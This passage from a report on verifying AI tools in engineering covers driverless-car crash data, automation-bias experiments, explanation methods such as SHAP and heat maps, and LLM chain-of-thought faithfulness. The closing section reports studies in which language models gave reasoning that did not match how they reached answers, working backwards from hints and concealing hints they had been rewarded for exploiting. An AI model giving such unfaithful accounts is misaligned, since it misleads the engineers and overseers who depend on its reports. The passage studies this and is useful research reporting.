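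An engineer who looked only at the overall accuracy in the same study would not know that the model was worst at recognising the cases most relevant to safety. The model was right about which vehicle had struck the other in about 87 per cent of the crashes Jang could score. But the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, and the model identified only seven of these. The operators had written the reports, and the model's answers tended to follow their account.

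Better tests exposed all of these faults, so supporters of proven reliability can fairly argue for wider testing. Testers should use data from new places and deliberately change details that ought not to matter, but they can change only the details they think of.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Supporters of proven reliability also have much better evidence than they had in 2016. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the record does not pass their test because the vehicles were involved in serious crashes, the miles came from several versions of the software, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

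Waymo needs far fewer miles to draw conclusions about ordinary crashes than about deaths, because ordinary crashes are much more common. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It uses Waymo's own data from 56.7 million miles and compares eleven types of crash with police records of human drivers in the same areas. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to its longer record and reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure means about 3 such crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

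The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless vehicles and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) had not yet passed peer review when it came out in July. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same cities would have had about 203 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

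The same data leave other questions open:

- **Deaths.** None of the vehicles was in a fatal crash. Human drivers in those cities would have been in about 1.1 over the same distance, so they would have had a one-in-three chance of the same clean record. By June 2026 Waymo had driven far enough that human drivers would have been in about six, if its mix of cities had not changed much. A real comparison of deaths is therefore becoming possible.
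- **Particular places and people.** Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where it had just two crashes. With only three crashes involving cyclists, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human one. Waymo's later figures, with more miles, show 86 per cent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.
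- **Empty vehicles.** Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Looking at driverless vehicles from all companies, Jang calculates that this explains about 42 per cent of the gap between their crashes and human ones in how often someone is injured. It does not explain why Waymo's vehicles crash less often.
- **Other companies.** Operators must report crashes but not mileage, and few publish it. Without it nobody can tell how often their vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

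Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a system safe, because the human crash rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A city might reasonably expect a machine to do more than beat that rate.

Even so, the results are strong evidence that people can establish the safety of an opaque system from its record, at least for common types of harm in places where it already operates, since people outside Waymo could count the crashes without understanding its software. The results are weaker evidence about how to decide whether to release a system, because Waymo collected most of these miles after it had begun carrying passengers. Waymo says that its crash data do not determine whether a new version is "safe enough", and leaves that decision to its safety case. It also expanded slowly, from about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix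 in 2020 to nearly 21 million there in 2024. A company can expand this way when each failure harms only a few people and it can stop after the first bad signs.

### Structures that nobody can test in numbers

A dam's owner cannot build 3,000 copies of the dam and count how many fail. With a single test, the equation gives *p* = 0.95, so an engineer who fills the reservoir once without a failure can say, on statistics alone, only that the chance of failure is below 95 per cent.

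Because engineers understand mechanics, they can use one test of a bridge to predict how it will behave under many other loads. If a sound steel bridge carries 60 tonnes at midspan without permanent damage, it will carry 50 tonnes at the same point tomorrow, and an engineer can calculate what 50 tonnes would do elsewhere on the deck. No single test of a neural network can cover a range of inputs in this way.

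The maker of an AI tool that designs structures can test it on thousands of past designs, but few of these will be floating platforms or long-span roofs, whose failure would do the most harm. An engineer would learn more about such a roof from her own calculations than from these tests.

### What understanding adds to a test record

Understanding can make the same tests count for more. Suppose an engineer studies the circuit of the simple sag gauge on the footbridge and is 90 per cent sure that it has no design fault. If it has one, she expects it to fail once in every thousand uses. The gauge then passes 1,000 tests. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it has a fault falls from 10 per cent to

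(0.1 × 0.999^1000) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000) ≈ 0.039

and the chance that it fails at its next use is about 1 in 25,000. An engineer who knew nothing about the gauge, and thought every failure rate equally plausible, would have to put that chance at about 1 in 1,000 after the same tests. The benefit is only as good as the 90 per cent, however. The designers of Sleipner A were confident too.

Understanding a system also helps an engineer judge whether its old record still applies. In principle, testers must start counting again whenever a system changes. But if an update to an ordinary program alters only the colour of a warning light, an engineer who can read the code can safely keep the old results. When a company retrains a neural network, every number in it may change, and the company has to repeat the tests to find out how its behaviour has changed. Waymo's record suggests that a system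 can stay reliable through such changes. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64 and 55 per cent below those of human drivers, so the advantage has lasted through years of changes.

Sometimes understanding how a system works adds nothing useful. If a contractor uses an AI model to predict the strength of concrete, but a laboratory crushes samples from every batch before anyone removes the supports, knowing how the model works will not make the building any safer. Such knowledge also adds little when a system has a long record under unchanged conditions. An official in Phoenix deciding whether Waymo's present vehicles may keep running on the same streets would learn little from their source code beyond what 92 million local miles have already shown. An official in Buffalo, New York, has a harder decision, because none of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much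 snow. She would need to know how the vehicles find the edge of the road when snow covers it, or else insist on winter tests before the vehicles carry anyone.

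## Whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes

In several experiments, people who saw explanations with an AI's advice were more accurate overall than people given the same advice alone, but mostly because they accepted more of the correct advice. People who want engineers to understand their AI tools usually expect a different benefit, that engineers who see why a model produced an output will be better at noticing when it is wrong. Explanations seem to help most with this when people can quickly check the answer themselves.

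### Automation bias and how to measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for other evidence, or despite having evidence against it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it, and missed events that the aid failed to report. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments, which were fully reliable.

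An engineer who uses AI to grade culverts could make both kinds of error. She might never open the photograph of a cracked culvert because the program passed it, or she might order repairs to a sound one because the program failed it. Missing the crack is more dangerous and also harder to prevent with explanations, since she would have to read one for each of the thousands of culverts that seem to need no attention.

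The simplest measure of automation bias is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. This overstates the problem, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. If engineers accept 40 per cent of an AI tool's wrong designs, but would have made the same errors in 25 per cent of cases without it, the tool accounts for only 15 percentage points. Researchers therefore need a group that works without AI, or they must ask each person for an answer before and after the advice. For numerical answers, they can then calculate the weight of advice:

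*W* = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *m* is the model's estimate and *u*₂ is the person's final estimate. If an engineer first thinks a retaining wall needs a base 2.0 metres wide, the model estimates 3.0 and she settles on 2.5, the weight is 0.5. A high weight is a problem only when the model's estimate is wrong.

Even then, accepting the advice may have been reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. When unsure, the person should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld would judge people by whether they rely on whichever is more likely to be right, not by how each case turns out.

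Overall accuracy can hide what happens to the mistakes. For a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a part is defective, it is

*A* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*

where *a* is the share of the AI's outputs that are right, *r* is the share of right outputs that people accept, and *w* is the share of wrong outputs that they overrule. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a change in *r* affects overall accuracy nine times as much as an equal change in *w*. An explanation can therefore make people more accurate on average and worse at catching mistakes. Some trials cannot detect this at all. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

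### Apartment prices and beer reviews

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited from a website that pays for small tasks. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The simpler of two formulas started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

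People who saw the simple formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

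In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The problem returned in the fourth experiment, but a warning about the apartment's unusual mix of rooms essentially eliminated it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself. These results give engineers another reason to make their own estimates before they see the AI's. Firms could also flag designs unlike those the model learned from.

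The participants were not property experts, and they knew far less about apartments than an engineer reading a formula for slab strength would know about slabs. The researchers, however, could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, which is why they chose the apartment with three bathrooms. They point out that such a case would have been harder to find with an opaque model. Reading the model helped people who had time to study it for faults, as it had helped Caruana's team with pneumonia, but not people who had to judge one apartment after another.

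Several earlier studies seemed to show that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI 74.6 per cent. Anything that persuaded people to defer to the AI would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them reason about the task.

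Bansal and colleagues chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 users to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. People who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

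On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious to a human reader. An engineer will similarly find it easier to reject the explanation for an obvious error than for a subtle one.

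### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Experts can also miss a mistake when the explanation contains a clue to it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital clinicians on nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0 per cent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them.

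The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps showed that these models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Biased advice still lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 points without them. The difference of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

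A clinician who sees a coloured patch over a bone has to work out for herself that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. She may instead assume that the patch marks something she missed. Even if she concludes that the model's reason is bad, she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment with experts, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

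### Heat maps on circuit boards and lungs

The best evidence that explanations help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, including some quality engineers, looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. Each worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the AI. About half also saw a heat map marking where the AI had found something unusual. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without heat maps.

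| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for defective items and one for sound ones. In the factory, heat maps improved every measure without slowing the workers down. The radiologists also became more accurate, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. The equation above shows how both can be true. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong about 5 of the 50 X-rays, so *a* is 0.9. Without heat maps, the radiologists' overall accuracy was

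0.9 × 0.724 + 0.1 × 0.577 ≈ 0.71

and with them it was

0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.508 ≈ 0.79

The whole gain came from people accepting more of the system's correct outputs. Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the heat maps did not affect how often people missed one, which is the most serious mistake.

The AI was also wrong about only 5 of the 200 circuit boards, so the factory result for how often workers overruled its mistakes depends on very few images. Workers with heat maps found about three more of the 28 defects than workers without them. On average, less than one of those three could have been a defect that the AI missed. The others were defects that the AI had flagged but workers without heat maps had approved anyway, presumably because they could not see what was wrong.

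This improves safety, even though it has little to do with catching the AI's mistakes. An engineer who dismisses a true alarm from the footbridge monitor puts people at risk, just as she would by trusting a false all-clear. An explanation that directs her to the damaged connection might keep her from dismissing the alarm. Senoner and colleagues tested only heat maps and visual inspection, and 14 per cent of their images contained a defect or lesion, a higher share than the participants would normally see at work.

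### Explanations that let people check the answer

The factory worker could look at the marked spot, compare it with the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions to the extent that they allow this kind of check. In their example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out. A person who sees only the answer must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can confirm in seconds that it never crosses a wall. Many mathematical problems also take very long to solve, but their solutions are quick to check.

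To support their argument that explanations help when they let people verify an AI's answer, Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation mostly described how the AI had reached its answer. In 21 of these, people with the AI failed to beat whichever did better alone, and in the remaining three they did just as well without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but it includes only five successes, and Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results had been published.

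Their proposal explains most of the differences between the experiments. The apartment formula showed how the model arrived at a price, but not whether the price was right. The highlighted words in a beer review might all be positive while the last sentence, which the AI did not highlight, was harshly critical of the beer. A radiologist could look at the marked part of a lung, but had no picture of the same lung without a lesion for comparison.

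Ease of verification explains less well why people correct a model better when they make their own estimate first, since estimating first doesn't make the explanation easier to verify. People also have to pay attention to the case. An explanation may sometimes encourage this even when it supports a wrong answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), a study of people without medical training who read radiology reports, some readers began with a wrong answer, saw the AI's explanation for its own wrong answer, and switched to the right answer.

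An explanation may also help people check one answer but not the opposite one. If the path an AI draws through a maze runs into a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Likewise, an engineer can confirm a crack that a program marks on a photograph, but if the program reports no crack, it marks nothing, and she must search the whole photograph herself.

Structural design suits this kind of explanation unusually well. Suppose an AI tool designs a steel frame whose members can bend a long way without snapping or buckling. The frame will carry its load, by a theorem of plastic design, if some set of internal forces balances the load without exceeding the steel's strength anywhere. The tool could supply such a set with the design, and an engineer, or a short program she trusts, could check the balance at every joint and the strength of every member. The check would work whether or not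 those forces were the tool's real reason for choosing the design.

At the other extreme, a prediction of when a buried pipe will burst is very hard to check. An engineer can agree that a pipe is at risk because it is old and lies in wet soil, and still be unable to tell whether the model's figure is right. Fok and Weld accept that no form of explanation will make such predictions easy to verify, because the outcome depends partly on things neither the person nor the AI can observe.

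### Explanations from language models

An LLM can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help experts. The study gave 20 cases with medical images to 101 American radiologists. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

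Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Part of this advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it did not. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong.

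Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with a list of possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted it 30.4 per cent of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a brief text accepted it about as often, 25.0 or 30.6 per cent of the time depending on whether the text was correct. Those who saw the list accepted its first entry 63.3 or 80.0 per cent of the time. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists in the study.

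Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looked like a complete set, which discouraged the radiologists from considering anything else. The same could happen to an engineer who asks an LLM for five possible causes of a crack, even though asking for five seems more cautious than asking for one. She could guard against it by writing her own list before reading the LLM's.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

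*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 of the typical spread of individual scores (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Combining them brought gains when people were better than the AI at the task and losses when the AI was better. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference.

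Newer evidence changes the last result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But people with AI still did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed that comparison.

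This is weak evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because the analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. The results also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality. The comparison is with people who had no AI, so the same pattern would appear if explanations only persuaded people to follow a good AI.

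Average accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, though some are far more dangerous than others. Supporters of proven reliability would therefore need more than the negative figures to justify letting whichever is more accurate, the person or the AI, work alone. In the lung experiment, the AI alone found 71.4 per cent of the lesions, while radiologists with the AI found 90.4 per cent. The radiologists also raised more false alarms, but that is usually worth accepting when a missed lesion could be cancer.

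### Whether human oversight works at all

Many rules rely on a person reviewing an AI system's output to catch its mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security, help agencies justify using faulty algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

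Green proposes holding institutions accountable for deciding to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case. This would be a demanding standard for engineering. PEGNL, for example, cites no experiment showing how many errors its stricter reviews catch.

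Part of this criticism applies less to engineering. Government algorithms often predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and an official cannot check the prediction when she makes the decision, whereas the designer of a retaining wall can calculate whether it will slide. People also oversee AI well in some settings. Even the Siemens workers without heat maps overruled 86 per cent of the AI's mistakes.

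The reply works only for rules that specify a real check. An engineer who is only required to look over the output and apply her judgment is in much the same position as Green's officials. A regulator could also accept Green's proposal and still keep the accountable engineer, provided that someone measured how well she catches mistakes.

### What a trial with engineers would measure

None of these experiments asked practising engineers to check a safety-related design. The one with quality engineers at Siemens came closest, but they were inspecting finished circuit boards. A trial could ask engineers to check 20 retaining wall designs produced by AI, four of them unsafe. One unsafe design might have a base too narrow for wet clay. Another might lack drainage, which would test whether engineers notice an omission.

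The organisers would assign the engineers at random to see the design alone, the design with the AI's written reasoning, or the design with a calculation they could check. Another group could get no explanation but spend the same amount of time on their own hand calculations, since reading an explanation takes time from such work in practice. A further group could receive scrambled reasons, as in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, where researchers shuffled the reasons for recommended insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If engineers accepted designs just as readily with scrambled reasons as with the real ones, the explanations would be persuading them without informing them.

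The most important result would be the share of unsafe designs that each group passed. The organisers should also record how many sound designs the engineers rejected and how long they took. Suppose engineers catch 60 per cent of unsafe designs without an explanation and 75 per cent with a good one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group would need about

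7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

reviews of unsafe designs. At four per engineer, that is 38 engineers in each group, and somewhat more in practice because one engineer's answers tend to resemble each other. A large professional society could probably recruit that many.

The engineers would probably be more alert than usual, because they would know they were in a trial and would soon notice that faults were common. A firm could get a more realistic figure by occasionally adding a faulty design to its ordinary reviews and removing it before construction. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

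## Whether the explanations match how the system works

An explanation can persuade an engineer and still be false. Suppose the culvert program identifies defects by the yellow markers that one inspection crew left beside damaged culverts. It flags a photograph of a cracked culvert, and its heat map highlights the crack, but only because the crack has sharp edges. The engineer concludes that the program can recognise cracks. She is right to order the repair, but she may now trust the program with photographs from crews that use no markers. Without the explanation, she might have tested it on those photographs first.

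She needs a faithful explanation if she wants to use it to predict how the system will behave on other culverts or to decide whether to approve the system.

### How after-the-fact explanations work

Most of these methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output. For a photograph, the inputs are the pixels, and the simplest heat map shows the gradient:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image and *S* is the network's score for a label such as "cracked". A pixel appears bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Other heat maps modify this calculation. GradCAM calculates the gradient at a late stage of the network, where each value covers a patch of the image, so its maps are coarse. Guided BackProp discards negative values while working back through the network, which produces sharper maps.

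LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses only a model's inputs and outputs, without examining its internal workings. To explain one reading from the footbridge monitor, it would create thousands of slightly altered copies of the reading, run the monitor on each, and fit a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In that formula, the damage score might rise by 0.2 for each 1 per cent drop in frequency and hardly change with temperature. The formula could be accurate for a mild day in May but wrong for a hard frost, when temperature may matter much more.

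SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a water main will burst this year from its age and its soil. For one old pipe in wet clay, the predictions are:

| Inputs supplied | Predicted chance of a burst |
|---|---|
| Neither (the town's average) | 2% |
| Age only | 5% |
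| Soil only | 4% |
| Age and soil | 11% |

Age adds 3 percentage points if it comes first and 7 if it comes after soil. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

φ(age) = ½[(5 − 2) + (11 − 4)] = 5

φ(soil) = ½[(4 − 2) + (11 − 5)] = 4

Together they account for the 9 points between this pipe and the average. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them. Programs also need a rule for leaving an input out. A common rule is to replace it with values from other pipes in the data, which can describe pipes that never existed, such as a plastic main from 1920.

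### What SHAP reports, and what engineers may read into it

The 5 points for age show how much the model's prediction depends on age, but not that age makes pipes burst. Suppose the town laid iron pipes until 1960 and plastic ones afterwards, and the bursts happen because iron corrodes in wet clay. A model could predict bursts well from age and soil alone, and SHAP would correctly attribute much of the prediction to age. An engineer who took age for the physical cause might lay new iron pipe in wet clay and expect it to last for decades.

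Structural engineers use SHAP to check whether a model is consistent with mechanics. In 2020 Mangalathu, Hwang and Jeon applied it to a model that predicts how reinforced concrete columns and shear walls fail, and concluded that a member's geometry and reinforcement were critical. Mechanics supports that conclusion, but SHAP alone could not have established it. If laboratories had happened to put little reinforcement in most of their slender columns, a model might have relied on slenderness when reinforcement was the real cause.

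A model's predictions can also change in the direction mechanics predicts but by a dangerously wrong amount. The slab model described earlier predicts a strength of 120 kilonewtons per metre of width at a depth of 200 mm and 540 at 900 mm. With the 200 mm slab as the baseline, SHAP would attribute an increase of 420 kilonewtons per metre to the extra depth. An engineer would expect depth to add strength, so this would look reassuring. However, Eurocode 2 gives an increase of only about 277, and the SHAP value would not show that the model had no correction for size.

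Even so, a faithful explanation of a bad model is useful to someone who reads it correctly. For example, a faithful explanation of the pneumonia network might have revealed the asthma rule to a doctor who understood that the rule described the network, not asthma itself.

### Testing heat maps

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a large network's output, so they usually cannot check directly whether an explanation is right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for explanations that could not be right. They replaced the learned weights in trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heat map meant to explain the network's output should change if it depends on that learning.

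Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Maps from Guided BackProp, and from Guided BackProp combined with GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers they scrambled. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one cannot show an engineer what the trained network learned.

With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. The positive and negative values had become unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a person glancing at the picture could have missed this. The same happened when they multiplied the gradient by the image. Both methods include the image in the calculation, so its shapes show through whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a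 simple program that outlines shapes without using a network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

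Later work complicates these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. In its modified version, each image contained two objects, and only one determined the label. Guided BackProp passed because it highlighted that object and its maps looked different for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do respond to changes in the weights.

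A method that fails the original test on one set of images may therefore still work on others. Passing proves little too, since a map can change with the network and still highlight the wrong things. A firm would learn more by planting a fault in its own kind of data. It could train a copy of the culvert program on photographs in which every damaged culvert has a coloured marker, confirm that erasing the marker makes the score collapse, and check whether the heat map highlights the marker. If the method fails this test, its results should not reassure anyone about the real program.

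### When methods disagree

An engineer might try several explanation methods and trust whatever they have in common. In interviews with 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four sets of data. One measure is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common:

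agreement = |top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*

On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, methods scored somewhat better on this measure, the share of top inputs that two methods have in common, than on most others. But the data had only seven inputs and the researchers compared the top five, so any two methods had to share at least three and could not score below 0.6. Agreement was lower on stricter measures. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs agreed on both the identity and position of fewer than one in ten of the top words.

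The explanation methods LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both worked with large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The correlation between two gradient methods that worked with single pixels was only 0.001.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose the footbridge monitor calculates its score, *S*, as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* rises as the frequency falls. The slope of this curve is *S*(1 − *S*), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. If a large drop in frequency pushes the score to 0.99, a gradient method will give frequency little weight, because a small further drop would barely change the score. SHAP will attribute nearly all of the increase in the score to frequency, because the score would have been low at the usual frequency.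 An engineer who wants to know why the alarm sounded needs the SHAP result.

Few practitioners seem to choose between methods on such grounds. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would reduce users' confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so an engineer would still need to test whether each one reveals a planted fault.

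### The written reasoning of language models

Many LLMs now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. For a retaining wall, these steps may resemble an engineer's calculation note, with assumptions, formulas and a conclusion. An engineer's note normally records the calculation she used, but the steps an LLM writes can leave out how it actually reached its answer.

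In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every important cause, and the steps should follow proper standards such as logic. They describe the last condition as less strict, because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

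An AI model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Researchers who traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by a shortcut, something like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. They also gave it a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

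Similarly, if the engineer designing the retaining wall mentions that her client hopes for a base 2.0 metres wide, an LLM might choose soil properties that make 2.0 metres sufficient and never mention the client's hopes.

The most common test of faithfulness checks whether a model discloses that it used a hint. Researchers ask a question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and look at the cases where the model switched to that answer. Since the hint evidently caused the switch, faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

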